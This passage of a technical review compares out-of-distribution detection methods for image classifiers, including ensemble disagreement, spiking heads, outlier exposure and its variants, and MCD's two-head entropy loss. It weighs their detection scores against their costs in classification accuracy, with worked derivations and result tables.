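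When Rubinstein and colleagues trained only the last layer of each ensemble member, the AUROC on iNaturalist fell from 97.7% to 96.4%. They attribute this to the convex loss, which draws the members towards similar weights despite the pressure to disagree. When they instead chose about 18,000 hard pictures before training and applied the agreement loss only to those, the AUROC was 96.0%, so it seems to help to keep updating each picture's weight as the ensemble learns.

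### Disagreeing on blurred pictures

Anumasa and colleagues, whose five spiking heads share a frozen backbone, separate the pictures that the heads should classify from those on which they should disagree. Their loss is

$$L = L_{\text{class}} - 0.3\, D,$$

where $L_{\text{class}}$ is the average cross-entropy on sharp pictures and $D$ is the heads' average mutual information on blurred ones. The blur replaces each pixel with the average of a square of 5 to 11 pixels on a side, in pictures that are 64 pixels wide. Blurred pictures have no influence on $L_{\text{class}}$, and sharp pictures have none on $D$.

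The researchers chose blur based on a trial with separate networks. Rotating the image or removing a small square hardly affected the networks' entropy, but random noise raised it from 0.08 to 0.65 and strong blur raised it to 0.75. Blur also preserves the large shapes and colours of a scene, which noise can destroy.

The main attraction is the low cost. A backbone has about 12.5 million parameters and a head about 0.1 million, so five heads add roughly 4% to the size of one network. With EuroSAT as the ID data and UCM as the OOD data, Anumasa and colleagues compared the following models, using the confidence of the averaged prediction as the score:

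| Model | Size, in networks | Spikformer AUROC | Spikformer accuracy | ResNet19 AUROC | ResNet19 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 1 | 89.53% | 97.58% | 88.96% | 98.08% |
| One backbone, five heads | 1.04 | 94.82% | 97.56% | 89.90% | 98.08% |
| Five networks | 5 | 94.84% | 98.44% | 91.84% | 98.56% |
| Three backbones, five heads each | 3.12 | 97.12% | 98.30% | 92.10% | 98.50% |

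For Spikformer, one backbone with five heads detected OOD images as well as five complete networks did. It was less accurate because the heads all use the same features, so averaging their outputs corrects few mistakes. For both designs, three backbones with five heads each had a higher AUROC than five complete networks, with about 38% fewer parameters and 40% fewer backbone evaluations. Anumasa and colleagues counted parameters and operations but did not measure energy use on real hardware.

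Part of the single-backbone gain may come from the additional heads rather than from their disagreement. The exact strength of the disagreement loss also seems to matter little. When Anumasa and colleagues varied the weight of $D$ from 0.1 to 0.5 in ResNet19 with one backbone and five heads, FPR95 stayed between 36.9% and 38.0%, a smaller range than the typical variation between runs.

With the Mahalanobis detector, a single Spikformer network did as well as five heads. This detector measures how far a picture's features lie from the nearest class average, adjusted for how much each feature normally varies. Its AUROC on UCM was 95.09%, against 94.82% for the five heads. On ResNet19, however, it reached only 83.43%, well below the heads' 89.90%. The Spikformer backbone's features evidently contained enough information to recognise most of the OOD pictures, and training heads to disagree was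 only one way to use it.

### Why the costs in accuracy differ

SED lost 2.5 percentage points of accuracy in its milder version and almost all its accuracy in the extreme one, while the spiking heads lost 0.02 points or nothing. The difference probably arises because SED applies two conflicting losses to the same picture. The classification loss pushes every member towards the correct label, while the agreement loss pushes the members apart. A frozen backbone can't explain the difference, because Rubinstein and colleagues also froze most of their network.

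The conflict is easy to calculate for one training picture and two members that can choose any output. Let $w$ be the weight of the agreement loss relative to the average classification loss. The total is lowest when one member is certain of the correct class and the other gives that class a probability of

$$\frac{1}{1 + 2w}.$$

For $w = 0.1$, this is 83%, and the second member still predicts the correct class. For $w = 1$, it is 33%, and the second member may well predict a different class. If five members all predict different classes, at most one can be right, and there is no majority to determine the averaged prediction. A real network's outputs for different pictures aren't independent, so pressure to disagree on hard pictures also affects easier ones with similar features.

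This conflict arises for the spiking heads only indirectly, when a blurred picture has features like those of a sharp one. The reward for disagreeing is also limited to a 0.48 reduction in loss, because the mutual information of five heads can't exceed $\log 5$, or 1.61. SED's agreement loss, by contrast, grows without limit as two members become certain of the same class. The margin in Vyas and colleagues' loss also limits the reward for disagreeing, and removing it lowered their accuracy by 7 percentage points.

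The data and the tuning differ as well. EuroSAT has ten classes and an ordinary network classifies about 98% of its pictures correctly, so few pictures lie near a decision boundary. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, many of which overlap, and SED concentrates on the pictures where they overlap. Rubinstein and colleagues tried values of $\lambda$ from 0 to 5 and report the ensembles that detected best, whatever their accuracy. Anumasa and colleagues used one fixed weight in their main experiments. Nobody has applied both losses to the same network and dataset, so we don't know how much each factor contributes.

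The spiking heads may also be less accurate in ways the reported figures don't show, because Anumasa and colleagues measured accuracy only on unaltered test pictures. Accuracy could have dropped considerably on blurred pictures of familiar land types, such as a satellite might take through haze.

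## Is one head with high entropy on outliers enough?

MCD trains its first head to spread probability evenly over the classes on unfamiliar pictures, and its second head to concentrate it on one class. Outlier exposure (OE) trains a single ordinary classifier to spread probability evenly on such pictures. If OE detects OOD inputs equally well, the second head is unnecessary.

### The outlier exposure loss

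Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich introduced the method in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*. With $K$ classes, its loss on labelled ID pictures and known outliers is

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[-\log p(y \mid x)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p(k \mid x')\Big].$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy on a labelled image $x$. The second penalizes the output for an outlier $x'$. With ten classes, this penalty is lowest, at 2.30, when all classes have equal probability. If one class gets 99% and the other nine share the rest equally, the penalty is 6.12. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich chose a weight $\lambda$ of 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text so that the effect on classification accuracy would be negligible.

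They usually first trained a classifier normally, then fine-tuned it with both terms, for ten epochs in most of the image experiments. The outliers for CIFAR came from a very large collection of small web pictures, and the OOD test pictures from other collections. Fine-tuning raised the average AUROC of the highest softmax probability from 89.3% to 97.8% on CIFAR-10, from 73.1% to 87.9% on CIFAR-100, and from 66.5% to 90.6% on Places365, a collection of scenes. Unlike Yu and Aizawa, they did not tune their settings on the OOD test collections.

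The outliers did not have to resemble the test pictures closely. A classifier of house numbers trained with natural photographs as outliers could also detect emojis and letters from street signs. Using pictures distorted with noise as outliers did not improve detection of new OOD pictures, because the classifier memorised the noise pattern.

A short calculation shows what the loss aims for. Suppose the network could give any output for any picture. Let $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ and $p_{\text{out}}(x)$ be the densities of ID pictures and training outliers, and let $c_k(x)$ be the true probability of class $k$ among ID pictures that look like $x$. The loss is then lowest when the output for class $k$ is

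$$w(x)\, c_k(x) + \big(1 - w(x)\big)\frac{1}{K}, \qquad w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x) + \lambda\, p_{\text{out}}(x)}.$$

The ideal output is thus a mixture of the ordinary prediction and a uniform one, and the uniform part grows as the picture becomes more typical of the outliers. For example, with ten classes and $\lambda = 0.5$, consider a picture whose most likely class has a true probability of 90%. If the picture is 20 times as likely among the outliers as among the ID pictures, the output for that class falls to 17%, which is still the highest of the ten. Mixing in a uniform distribution never changes the order of the classes, so OE wouldn't reduce accuracy in this ideal case. Any drop in accuracy must come from the limits of a real network and its training.

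### What could a second head add?

OE and MCD differ in more than the number of heads:

| | OE | MCD |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on labelled pictures | Cross-entropy for one head | Cross-entropy summed over two heads |
| Other training pictures | Known outliers, separate from the test pictures | An unlabelled mixture, usually the test pictures |
| Effect on the first head | Pulls its output towards uniform | Raises its entropy |
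| Effect on the second head | – | Lowers its entropy |
| Where the pressure ends | When the output is uniform | When the average entropy difference reaches 1.2 |
| Usual score | Highest probability | L1 distance between the heads |

The OE penalty and MCD's entropy term both make the first head less confident, but they differ in strength. With two classes and an output of (0.7, 0.3), the OE penalty pulls down the higher logit with a gradient of 0.20, and raising the entropy gives a similar gradient of 0.18. At (0.99, 0.01), the gradients are 0.49 and 0.05, so OE corrects a very confident mistake about ten times as strongly. That is useful when every penalised picture is an outlier. MCD's unlabelled set also contains familiar pictures, which the classifier usually labels with confidence, so a weaker pull on confident outputs probably does less damage there.

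The second head could show how certain an ordinary classifier would be. Suppose a classifier sorts photographs into ten dishes, and one photograph is equally likely to show ramen or pho and looks nothing like the training outliers. The ideal OE output is 50% for each of those two dishes. Another photograph looks more like the outliers, so that $w = 0.5$, but 90% of the ID pictures that resemble it show ramen. The ideal OE output for ramen is again 50%, so we can't tell the two photographs apart by their highest probability.

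A second head trained only on the labels would give ramen 50% for the ambiguous dish and 90% for the unusual photograph, so the L1 distance between the heads would be 0 for the dish and 0.8 for the photograph. MCD's second head only approximates this, because its loss also pushes it towards certainty on every unlabelled picture, including ambiguous ones.

None of the evidence isolates this benefit. Yu and Aizawa's ablations keep both heads. A direct test would be to train the same network on the same pictures without the second head's entropy term, and use the first head's entropy as the score. Two earlier results suggest that this simpler detector would do well. MCD's first head gives nearly uniform outputs on OOD pictures, and Choi and colleagues' single network slightly outperforms the ERD ensemble.

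### The cost in accuracy

Four groups give the accuracy of a plain classifier and of a comparable one trained with OE. Wu, Jiang and colleagues, in *Towards In-Distribution Compatible Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a conference paper from 2023, set out to explain why OE can harm ID classification. Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AOE*, tested new labels for the outliers. Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, compared detectors on photographs of apple leaves with four diseases or none. Shinohara and Aizawa (2026), in *Rank-1 Weight-Corrected Trainable Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, combined OE with a way of averaging a network's weights over the course of training. (This is Hiroaki Aizawa, not the Kiyoharu Aizawa who worked on MCD.)

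| Test | Plain | With OE | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, CIFAR-10, fine-tuned | 95.11% | 95.23% | +0.12 |
| Wu and colleagues, CIFAR-10, from scratch | 95.11% | 94.88% | −0.23 |
| Wu and colleagues, CIFAR-100, from scratch | 76.01% | 75.82% | −0.19 |
| Wan and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 95.06% | 94.63% | −0.43 |
| Wan and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | 77.25% | 76.84% | −0.41 |
| Wan and colleagues, 200 ImageNet classes | 86.37% | 85.78% | −0.59 |
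| Shah, apple leaves | 93.4% | 93.6% | +0.2 |
| Shinohara and Aizawa, CIFAR-100, fine-tuned | 73.94% | 73.94% | 0 |
| Shinohara and Aizawa, CIFAR-100, averaged weights | 72.55% | 69.94% | −2.61 |

Apart from the averaged weights, the changes in accuracy are small, and several are no larger than the usual variation between runs. The clearest loss is on the 200 ImageNet classes, where accuracy fell by 0.59 points, with standard deviations of only about 0.1. Shah's figures are averages of per-class accuracy, and with 3,135 test pictures a gain of 0.2 points is roughly six pictures. Shinohara and Aizawa's two identical values are a little suspicious, since the same networks' detection scores differ. The match may be a coincidence, or one figure may have been copied.

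Methods that make the outliers harder can reduce accuracy much more. Wan and colleagues also tested DAL, which searches for the worst-case outliers near the given ones, and DOE, which creates hard outliers by altering the model. DAL's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92.95%, about two points below the plain classifier, and DOE's on the 200 ImageNet classes was 79.87%, a loss of 6.5 points. DOE's near-OOD detection there was also worse than ordinary OE's, with an AUROC of 83.2% compared with 84.5%.

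A developer who checks only accuracy on ordinary ID pictures could also miss most of the accuracy lost to OE. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without OE and tested both on covariate shifts. The shifts were 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur and fog, and two other collections with the same classes, STL-10 and CINIC-10. OE lowered accuracy on the shifted pictures by more than 10%, averaged over three runs. They also describe the loss on ordinary ID pictures as significant but give no number in the text. Wan and colleagues used the same type of network, the same outliers and the same number of epochs, and found an ID loss of only 0.43 points.

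The choice of outliers may explain part of this result. They came from ImageNet, as do many of the pictures in STL-10 and CINIC-10. The network may have learned to give high-entropy predictions on any ImageNet-like picture, including pictures of cats and trucks that it should recognise. This can't explain the losses on corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures, which don't come from ImageNet.

### Uncertainty about the class and uncertainty about the source

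Li and colleagues' criticism of OE belongs to a wider argument that a classifier's uncertainty answers the wrong question. Suppose a fraction $r$ of all inputs is OOD, and OOD inputs have density $q(x)$. By Bayes' rule, the probability that $x$ is OOD is

$$P(\text{OOD} \mid x) = \frac{r\, q(x)}{r\, q(x) + (1-r)\, p_{\text{in}}(x)}.$$

An ordinary classifier estimates $c_k(x)$, the probability of each class given that the picture is ID. The formula doesn't include $c_k(x)$, so confidence about the class doesn't necessarily mean that a picture is ID.

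Li and colleagues trained a small network to tell automobiles from trucks and then showed it dogs. It labelled many of the dogs as trucks, with the same range of confidence as for real trucks, so no threshold on confidence could separate the two. Large ImageNet networks were similarly confident about pictures of striped textures, and every uncertainty score they tried did about as well as guessing on these. The same problem can occur with text. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another had an ID accuracy of 96.3%, but an FPR95 of about 96% on sentence pairs from a collection of image captions.

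The argument applies to features as well as outputs. A network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks gave dogs almost the same features as cats, and the Mahalanobis detector separated dogs from the in-distribution pictures with an AUROC of only 53.7%. If two pictures have the same features, any head attached to those features must give them the same output, so adding heads to a fixed backbone can't solve this problem, however strongly the heads disagree on other inputs.

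The objection applies only partly to OE, because OE's ideal output depends on $p_{\text{out}}(x)$ as well as on $c_k(x)$. But $p_{\text{out}}$ describes the training outliers, while the formula requires the density of the OOD inputs that will actually arrive. In Li and colleagues' test, OE improved detection on most of the OOD collections with new classes but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the natural photographs used as outliers. The mixture also still gives ambiguous ID pictures a low maximum probability.

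A more direct solution would be to add an extra class for everything unfamiliar. Li and colleagues tried this by training a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The classifier put bottles and cans, which resemble cups, in the extra class, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. This result supports Țifrea and colleagues' objection to relying on known outliers.

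Shah doesn't discuss this argument, but the experiment is a partial counterexample to it. Shah gave the leaf classifier an extra class and trained it on 1,600 varied ImageNet-style photographs. On cars, textures and flowers from other collections, the AUROC was at least 99.9%, and accuracy on the leaves was 94.4%, one point higher than the plain classifier's. Leaves are an unusually favourable case, though. All the ID pictures show the same kind of object, so "not an apple leaf" is easier to learn than a category that has to exclude objects as different as keyboards and porcupines.

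The same experiment shows that a network's features may contain information that its output does not. In the plain leaf classifier, the highest probability had an AUROC of 41.5% on flowers, which is worse than guessing. Shah's later analysis gives 58%, which is still poor. The distance from a picture's features to those of the nearest training pictures reached 81%. Li and colleagues' examples prove that some errors are unavoidable for a given set of features, but how many depends on the network and the data. They estimate this unavoidable error at over 5% for ImageNet against similar new classes, even with the largest model they tested, which was pretrained on pictures from across the internet.

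### Changing the penalty and the labels

Several remedies keep the outliers but change what the network learns from them. Wu and colleagues object to the gradient of the OE penalty, which is proportional to $p_k - 1/K$ for the logit of class $k$. If a ten-class network assigns an outlier a 90% probability of being ramen, the penalty lowers the logit for ramen but raises the logits for all nine other dishes. They think this contradicts ordinary training, which raises a logit only when its class is correct. They also object that a high logit doesn't imply that a picture is typical of its class, and that the penalty can move the features of outliers through the region occupied by those of familiar pictures.

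Wu and colleagues' alternative, ICE, replaces the last layer with a trainable centre for each class and measures how far a picture's features are from each centre. Training pulls labelled pictures towards their own centre and pushes outliers away from the nearest one. When they trained from scratch, ICE reached 96.38% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 77.74% on CIFAR-100, 1.3 and 1.7 points above the plain classifiers. They suggest that the network learned useful new features from the outliers.

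ICE's detection was only slightly better than OE's, with an AUROC of 99.2% against 99.0% on CIFAR-10 and 90.9% against 90.5% on CIFAR-100. Some of the accuracy gain is also possible without the new last layer, since an ordinary last layer with a separate yes-or-no loss for each class reached 95.81% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Shah found a similar benefit from separate yes-or-no outputs without outliers. Accuracy on the leaves rose from 93.4% to 94.2%, and the AUROC on flowers rose to 79.4%.

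Wan and colleagues keep the ordinary classifier but replace the uniform label for outliers. They argue that a school bus resembles a truck more than it does a cat or a dog, and that a uniform label discards this information. Their method, AOE, divides the network's current logits by a learned temperature $T$ between 1 and 10 and uses the resulting probabilities as the outlier's label. For example, if the logits for cat, dog and truck are 0, 0 and 4, the network gives truck a probability of 96%. With $T = 4$, the new label gives truck 58% and each of the others 21%.

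The theoretical case for AOE starts from the separation $\Delta$, the average confidence on ID pictures minus the average confidence on OOD pictures. Let $\mu_{\text{in}}$ and $\mu_{\text{out}}$ be the average leads of the highest logit over the second highest on the two kinds of picture, and let $\nu^2$ be the variance of that lead on OOD pictures. Wan and colleagues derive the bound

$$\Delta \le \frac{1}{1+e^{-\mu_{\text{in}}}} - \frac{1}{1+a} - \frac{a}{2(1+a)^2}\,\nu^2 + R, \qquad a = (K-1)\,e^{-\mu_{\text{out}}},$$

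where $R$ collects smaller terms. They interpret it as a trade-off. Reducing the lead on outliers improves separation at first, but reducing it too far supposedly makes the variance term harmful.

The formula doesn't support the second half of this claim. With ten classes, an average lead of 2.2 subtracts $0.5 + 0.125\nu^2$ from the bound, while a lead of zero subtracts only $0.1 + 0.045\nu^2$. If every outlier has a uniform output, the variance is zero as well, and the bound is at its highest. The theorem also covers only the separation of scores, so it can't explain why OE lowers a classifier's ID accuracy.

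A second theorem shows that a training step with the softened label shrinks the lead less than a step with a uniform label. But AOE recalculates the label from the current output, so the label becomes more uniform as the output does. For any $T$ above 1, only a uniform output matches its own label. AOE therefore still moves the output toward uniform, but more gradually.

The experiments support AOE better than the theory does. On the 200 ImageNet classes, AOE's accuracy was 86.49%, slightly above the plain classifier's 86.37%, and the near-OOD AUROC rose from 84.5% with OE to 85.6%. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, AOE recovered only part of the lost accuracy, reaching 94.79% and 76.90%. It improved detection most on far-OOD pictures with CIFAR-100 as the ID data, raising the AUROC from 81.4% to 86.0%.

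It is less clear that preserving resemblances causes these gains. Wan and colleagues also tried random soft labels, which contain no information about whether a bus resembles a truck. On CIFAR-100, these gave a far-OOD AUROC of 84.1% and an accuracy of 77.10%, both higher than with uniform labels. On CIFAR-10, random soft labels had no such advantage over uniform labels, and AOE did better than both.

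Another problem arises when the outlier set accidentally contains ID pictures. The OE penalty is largest for confident outputs, so it pulls hardest on precisely these pictures. Fukuda and Aizawa (2024), in *Taylor Outlier Exposure*, limit the penalty by using only the first $t$ terms of the series

$$-\log p = \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \frac{(1-p)^n}{n}.$$

For a class with a probability of 0.01%, $-\log p$ is 9.2, but the first 20 terms add up to only about 3.6. The shortened series is also nearly flat at such low probabilities, so a confidently classified picture has little effect on training. In this respect, the method resembles MCD's first head more than the original OE does.

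With CIFAR-100 as the ID data and an outlier set in which only 5% of the pictures were real outliers, ordinary OE had an average AUROC of 71.9%, worse than the 79.5% of a classifier with no fine-tuning. The limited penalty raised OE's average to 84.6%. With a clean outlier set, the limited penalty made much less difference, at 91.6% against 90.0%. Fukuda and Aizawa report no ID accuracy, so it's unknown whether the limited penalty also protects classification.

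### Changing the fine-tuning

The training schedule can matter as much as the form of the loss. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich found that training from scratch with OE can detect outliers better than fine-tuning, but Shah could not get training from scratch to converge stably on about 10,000 leaf pictures. Fine-tuning worked only with a low learning rate and an initial period of classification training. With a high learning rate and a heavy penalty, the network moved towards uniform outputs even on the leaves.

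Shah's strongest detector without an extra class used the energy, the score that reflects the overall level of the logits. Fine-tuning lowered the energy on leaves and raised it on outliers until each passed a set limit. The AUROC on flowers was 95.2%, compared with 82.6% for OE, but accuracy fell from 93.4% to 92.3%. Shah describes accuracy as preserved, which is fair only if a 1.1-point loss is acceptable.

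WOODS, a method by Katz-Samuels and colleagues, instead makes accuracy an explicit constraint. Like MCD, it learns from an unlabelled mixture. It minimises the number of mixture pictures accepted as ID while keeping the false alarms and the classification loss below fixed limits. The weights that enforce those limits need tuning too. In Shah's first attempts, one of them grew until the mixture dominated training, and validation accuracy fell by 20%. After Shah capped the weight, accuracy was 91.6%, which is 1.8 points below the plain classifier's, and the AUROC on flowers was 76.2%.

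Shinohara and Aizawa start from trainable weight averaging, which saves a network's weights after each epoch and then searches for the best combination of them. They also let the search strengthen or weaken the largest component of the last layer's weight matrix, which earlier work had linked to overconfidence on OOD inputs. With OE, this correction raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 69.94% to 72.69%.

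The correction barely reduces the accuracy lost by adding OE. OE lowered the corrected network's accuracy by 2.35 points from 75.04%, compared with a loss of 2.61 points without the correction. The correction makes averaged networks more accurate in general. With the correction, OE raised the AUROC of the highest probability by 2.1 to 3.9 points on the three OOD collections that Shinohara and Aizawa tested.

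## Why does training for disagreement lower classification accuracy?

Yu and Aizawa report that fine-tuning their two-head network lowered its classification accuracy by 5%, which they attribute to a change in the decision boundary. They don't name the dataset or the network, or say which head made the predictions. The 5% could mean percentage points or a share of the original accuracy. A classifier that starts at 95% would fall to about 90% either way, roughly doubling its errors. One that starts at 77%, a typical figure for CIFAR-100, would fall to 72% or 73.2%, respectively. The code page by YU1ut gives no accuracy figures that would settle this.

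Part of the drop may come from the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, rather than from training for disagreement. Pre-training lowers the rate in two stages from 0.1 to 0.001, but fine-tuning returns it to 0.1 for ten epochs. Steps that large can lower a trained network's accuracy under any loss. Yu and Aizawa could have separated the two causes by fine-tuning a copy of the network at the same rate on the labelled pictures alone, but they report no such test.

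A later test by another group suggests that the learning rate is not the whole explanation. *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) compares several detectors after 100 epochs of training with a gradually falling learning rate. The unlabelled pictures came from TinyImageNet. ID accuracy was:

| Training data | Network | Plain classifier | MCD | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
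| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 95.02% | 90.56% | 4.46 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28 | 96.08% | 87.85% | 8.23 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 76.65% | 68.80% | 7.85 |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-28 | 80.25% | 68.80% | 11.45 |

The smallest loss is close to Yu and Aizawa's 5%, and the others are considerably larger.

### The push on a single picture

MCD's unsupervised loss raises the first head's entropy and lowers the second's. Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, give the gradient of the entropy with respect to the logit $z_i$ of class $i$:

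$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_i} = p_i\,\big(-\log p_i - H\big).$$

The gradient is negative for classes with probability above $e^{-H}$ and positive for classes with probability below it. The first head follows this gradient, so it lowers the logits of likely classes and raises those of unlikely ones, while the second head does the reverse.

The table below shows how the strength of the push on the ramen logit depends on the probability of ramen when the only two classes are ramen and pho. The last column gives the pull towards ramen that the same logit would get from a picture labelled ramen.

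| Probability of ramen | Entropy gradient | Pull of a ramen label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | −0.18 | 0.30 |
| 0.90 | −0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | −0.05 | 0.01 |

For confident predictions, the entropy push is stronger than the pull of the label. Suppose that every unlabelled picture is ramen and looks just like a labelled one. In Step B, the push and pull on the first head then balance when ramen has a probability of 78%. With ten classes, they balance at 48%, and each of the other nine classes gets about 6%. Step A trains on labels only and would raise both figures. In either case, the first head is much less confident, but ramen is still its most probable class, so its accuracy is unchanged.

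The same holds for unlabelled pictures in general, as long as the logits of each picture can move independently. When two classes have equal probability, training changes their logits by the same amount, so in small steps neither can overtake the other. The first head's top class loses its lead without falling behind, and the second head's top class extends its lead. If the second head gives a bowl of ramen 49% for ramen and 51% for pho, training makes it certain of pho, but its prediction was already wrong.

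Experiments by Pereyra and colleagues support this distinction between confidence and accuracy. They rewarded high entropy on labelled pictures, much as MCD does for its first head on unlabelled ones. On handwritten digits, the best weight for the reward was 1.0, the same as in MCD, and the error was 1.17%, compared with 1.28% with dropout alone. On CIFAR-10, with a weight of 0.1, the error was 6.77%, compared with 7.04%. This gain disappeared when they also trained on randomly altered copies of the pictures, but the lower confidence still didn't reduce accuracy.

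If a program averages the two heads' probabilities, lower confidence in one head can change the predicted class even when neither head's top class changes. Suppose the choice is between ramen and pho, and the first head gives ramen 60% while the second gives it 45%. The average is 52.5%, so the program predicts ramen. If training flattens the first head's output to 52%, the average falls to 48.5% and the program predicts pho. Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025) note in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* that temperature scaling, which divides a model's logits by a constant, can also change the top class of an average, even though it never changes a single model's top class.

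### How the push reaches other pictures

The logits of different pictures can't really change independently, because the network computes them all with the same weights. A weight update that makes one head less certain about a street photograph also changes that head's output for some of the dishes.

For example, suppose a head's logit for pho exceeds its logit for ramen by $x + b$, where $x$ is a fixed feature of the picture and only $b$ can change. The unlabelled batch contains a borderline bowl of ramen at $x = -0.2$, a borderline bowl of pho at $x = 0.2$ and a street at $x = 1.5$. Both heads start with $b = 0$ and label both dishes correctly. At first, the gradients from the two dishes cancel, so the street determines which way $b$ moves. Training the first head to be less certain about the street lowers $b$, and once $b$ is below −0.2, this head labels the borderline pho as ramen. Training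 the second head to be more certain about the street raises $b$, which moves its decision boundary in the opposite direction, and once $b$ is above 0.2, this head labels the borderline ramen as pho.

The labelled pictures counteract this only weakly if the head already classifies them with confidence, as it probably does for most of them after pre-training. Suppose one labelled bowl of ramen lies at $x = -3$ and one labelled bowl of pho at $x = 3$. When the second head's $b$ reaches 0.2, these two pull it back with an average gradient of 0.009, while the unlabelled batch pushes it up with 0.106. The labels therefore protect typical dishes much better than borderline ones, whose predicted class is most likely to change.

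Because Yu and Aizawa train the whole network in Step B, the push also reaches the backbone. If $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the heads' weight matrices, $f$ is a picture's features and $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the entropy gradients from the formula above, then

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial f}\big[H(p_1) - H(p_2)\big] = W_1^{\top} g_1 - W_2^{\top} g_2.$$

If the heads are identical, the two terms cancel and the backbone receives no gradient from them. As the heads diverge, training also moves the features towards regions where one head is uncertain and the other is certain. The backbone computes the features of every picture, so this shift can change the predicted class even for a dish that never appeared in an unlabelled batch. Freezing the backbone, as Anumasa and colleagues do, prevents the shift.

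Some of the unlabelled pictures show familiar dishes, and the loss treats them the same way as the picture of a street. *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* attributes the drop in accuracy under outlier exposure (OE) to such pictures when the outlier set mixes familiar and unfamiliar classes. With TinyImageNet as the outlier set, OE reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.94% to 91.87%. In the test portion of TinyImageNet, 1,207 of 10,000 pictures show something from a CIFAR-10 class, and the training portion probably has a similar share.

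The paper's remedy is to group all the pictures by their features. If labelled pictures from one class make up at least 80% of a group, the method gives the group's unlabelled pictures that label and removes them from the outlier set. Accuracy rose to 92.34% with this filter, and to 92.94% when the network was also trained to predict each picture's group.

The filter alone therefore recovered only about 0.5 of the 3.1 points, so either it missed many of the familiar pictures or most of the loss had another cause. The complete method also had mixed results on other combinations of network and data. Compared with OE, it raised accuracy by 1.8 points for WideResNet-28 on CIFAR-100 but lowered it by 2.0 points for ResNet-18 on the same data. In Wan and colleagues' experiments, OE lowered accuracy by only 0.43 points on CIFAR-10 when the outliers were chosen to exclude the trained classes. That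 comparison favours the explanation that familiar pictures among the outliers reduce accuracy, but the networks in the two studies were also trained differently.

### The margin and the share of unfamiliar pictures

MCD's unsupervised loss acts until the entropy difference, averaged over the whole unlabelled batch, reaches the margin of 1.2, so what the unfamiliar pictures don't contribute has to come from the familiar ones. Yu and Aizawa don't calculate how much that is, but the entropy difference on one picture can't exceed $\log K$ for $K$ classes. The calculation below assumes natural logarithms. If a fraction $\pi$ of the unlabelled pictures is OOD, these pictures can add at most $\pi \log K$ to the average, and the ID pictures must have an average difference of at least

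$$\frac{1.2 - \pi \log K}{1 - \pi}$$

for the loss to reach zero.

With 10 classes and half of the pictures OOD, the OOD pictures can contribute at most 1.15 to the batch average, which has to reach the margin of 1.2. If they contribute that much, the ID pictures need an average difference of only 0.10, which is harmless in itself. But the OOD pictures are unlikely to reach their maximum, and if they reach 85% of it, the ID pictures need an average difference of 0.44. Each picture's gradient is also the same whether the batch average is short of the margin by 0.05 or by 1, and it disappears only when the average passes 1.2.

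The problem is much worse when OOD pictures are rare. With 100 classes and 500 OOD pictures among 9,500, the OOD pictures can supply at most 0.24, so the ID pictures must average about 1.01. This is one of the mixtures that Yu and Aizawa tested on CIFAR-100, and their measured entropy differences agree well with the calculation:

| ID pictures | OOD pictures | Most that OOD can supply | Least ID average needed | Measured on ID | Measured on OOD |
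|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 9,000 | 2.30 | 0 | 0.05 | 3.08 |
| 9,000 | 2,000 | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 4.03 |
| 9,000 | 1,000 | 0.46 | 0.82 | 1.05 | 3.93 |
| 9,000 | 500 | 0.24 | 1.01 | 1.08 | 3.40 |

In the last row, the average over all 9,500 pictures is 1.20, which equals the margin. Training reached this target mainly by making the heads differ on familiar pictures.

We can't tell from an average difference of 1.08 how many of the ID pictures changed class. The second head may be certain about every ID picture while the first gives the same class about 85% and spreads the rest evenly, which would leave accuracy unaffected. Or the heads may agree perfectly on 77% of the ID pictures, while on the other 23% the first head gives all 100 classes equal probability and can no longer identify the class. The second case is unlikely, because those 23% would look just like ideal OOD pictures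 and the detection error would be at least 12%, but Yu and Aizawa measured 3.8%. Most of the disagreement on ID pictures must therefore be mild. Yu and Aizawa give no classification accuracy for any of these mixtures, so we don't know how much accuracy depends on the share of OOD pictures.

In practice, the share of OOD pictures could be even lower. If one unlabelled picture in a hundred is OOD and there are ten classes, the ID pictures need an average difference of 1.19, more than half the maximum of 2.30. A developer could lower the margin to suit the share of OOD pictures, but would have to know that share first.

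Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues (2022), in *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats*, avoid this problem by limiting what the ID pictures can contribute. If the detector in their method, WOODS, flags a share $a$ of ID pictures and accepts a share $b$ of OOD pictures, it accepts

$$(1-\pi)(1-a) + \pi b$$

of the unlabelled mixture. WOODS minimises this quantity but uses the labelled pictures to keep $a$ below a fixed limit. Once $a$ has reached its limit, the only way to accept less of the mixture is to reduce $b$, whatever the value of $\pi$. In MCD, by contrast, nothing but the labelled loss limits how much of the margin the familiar pictures supply.

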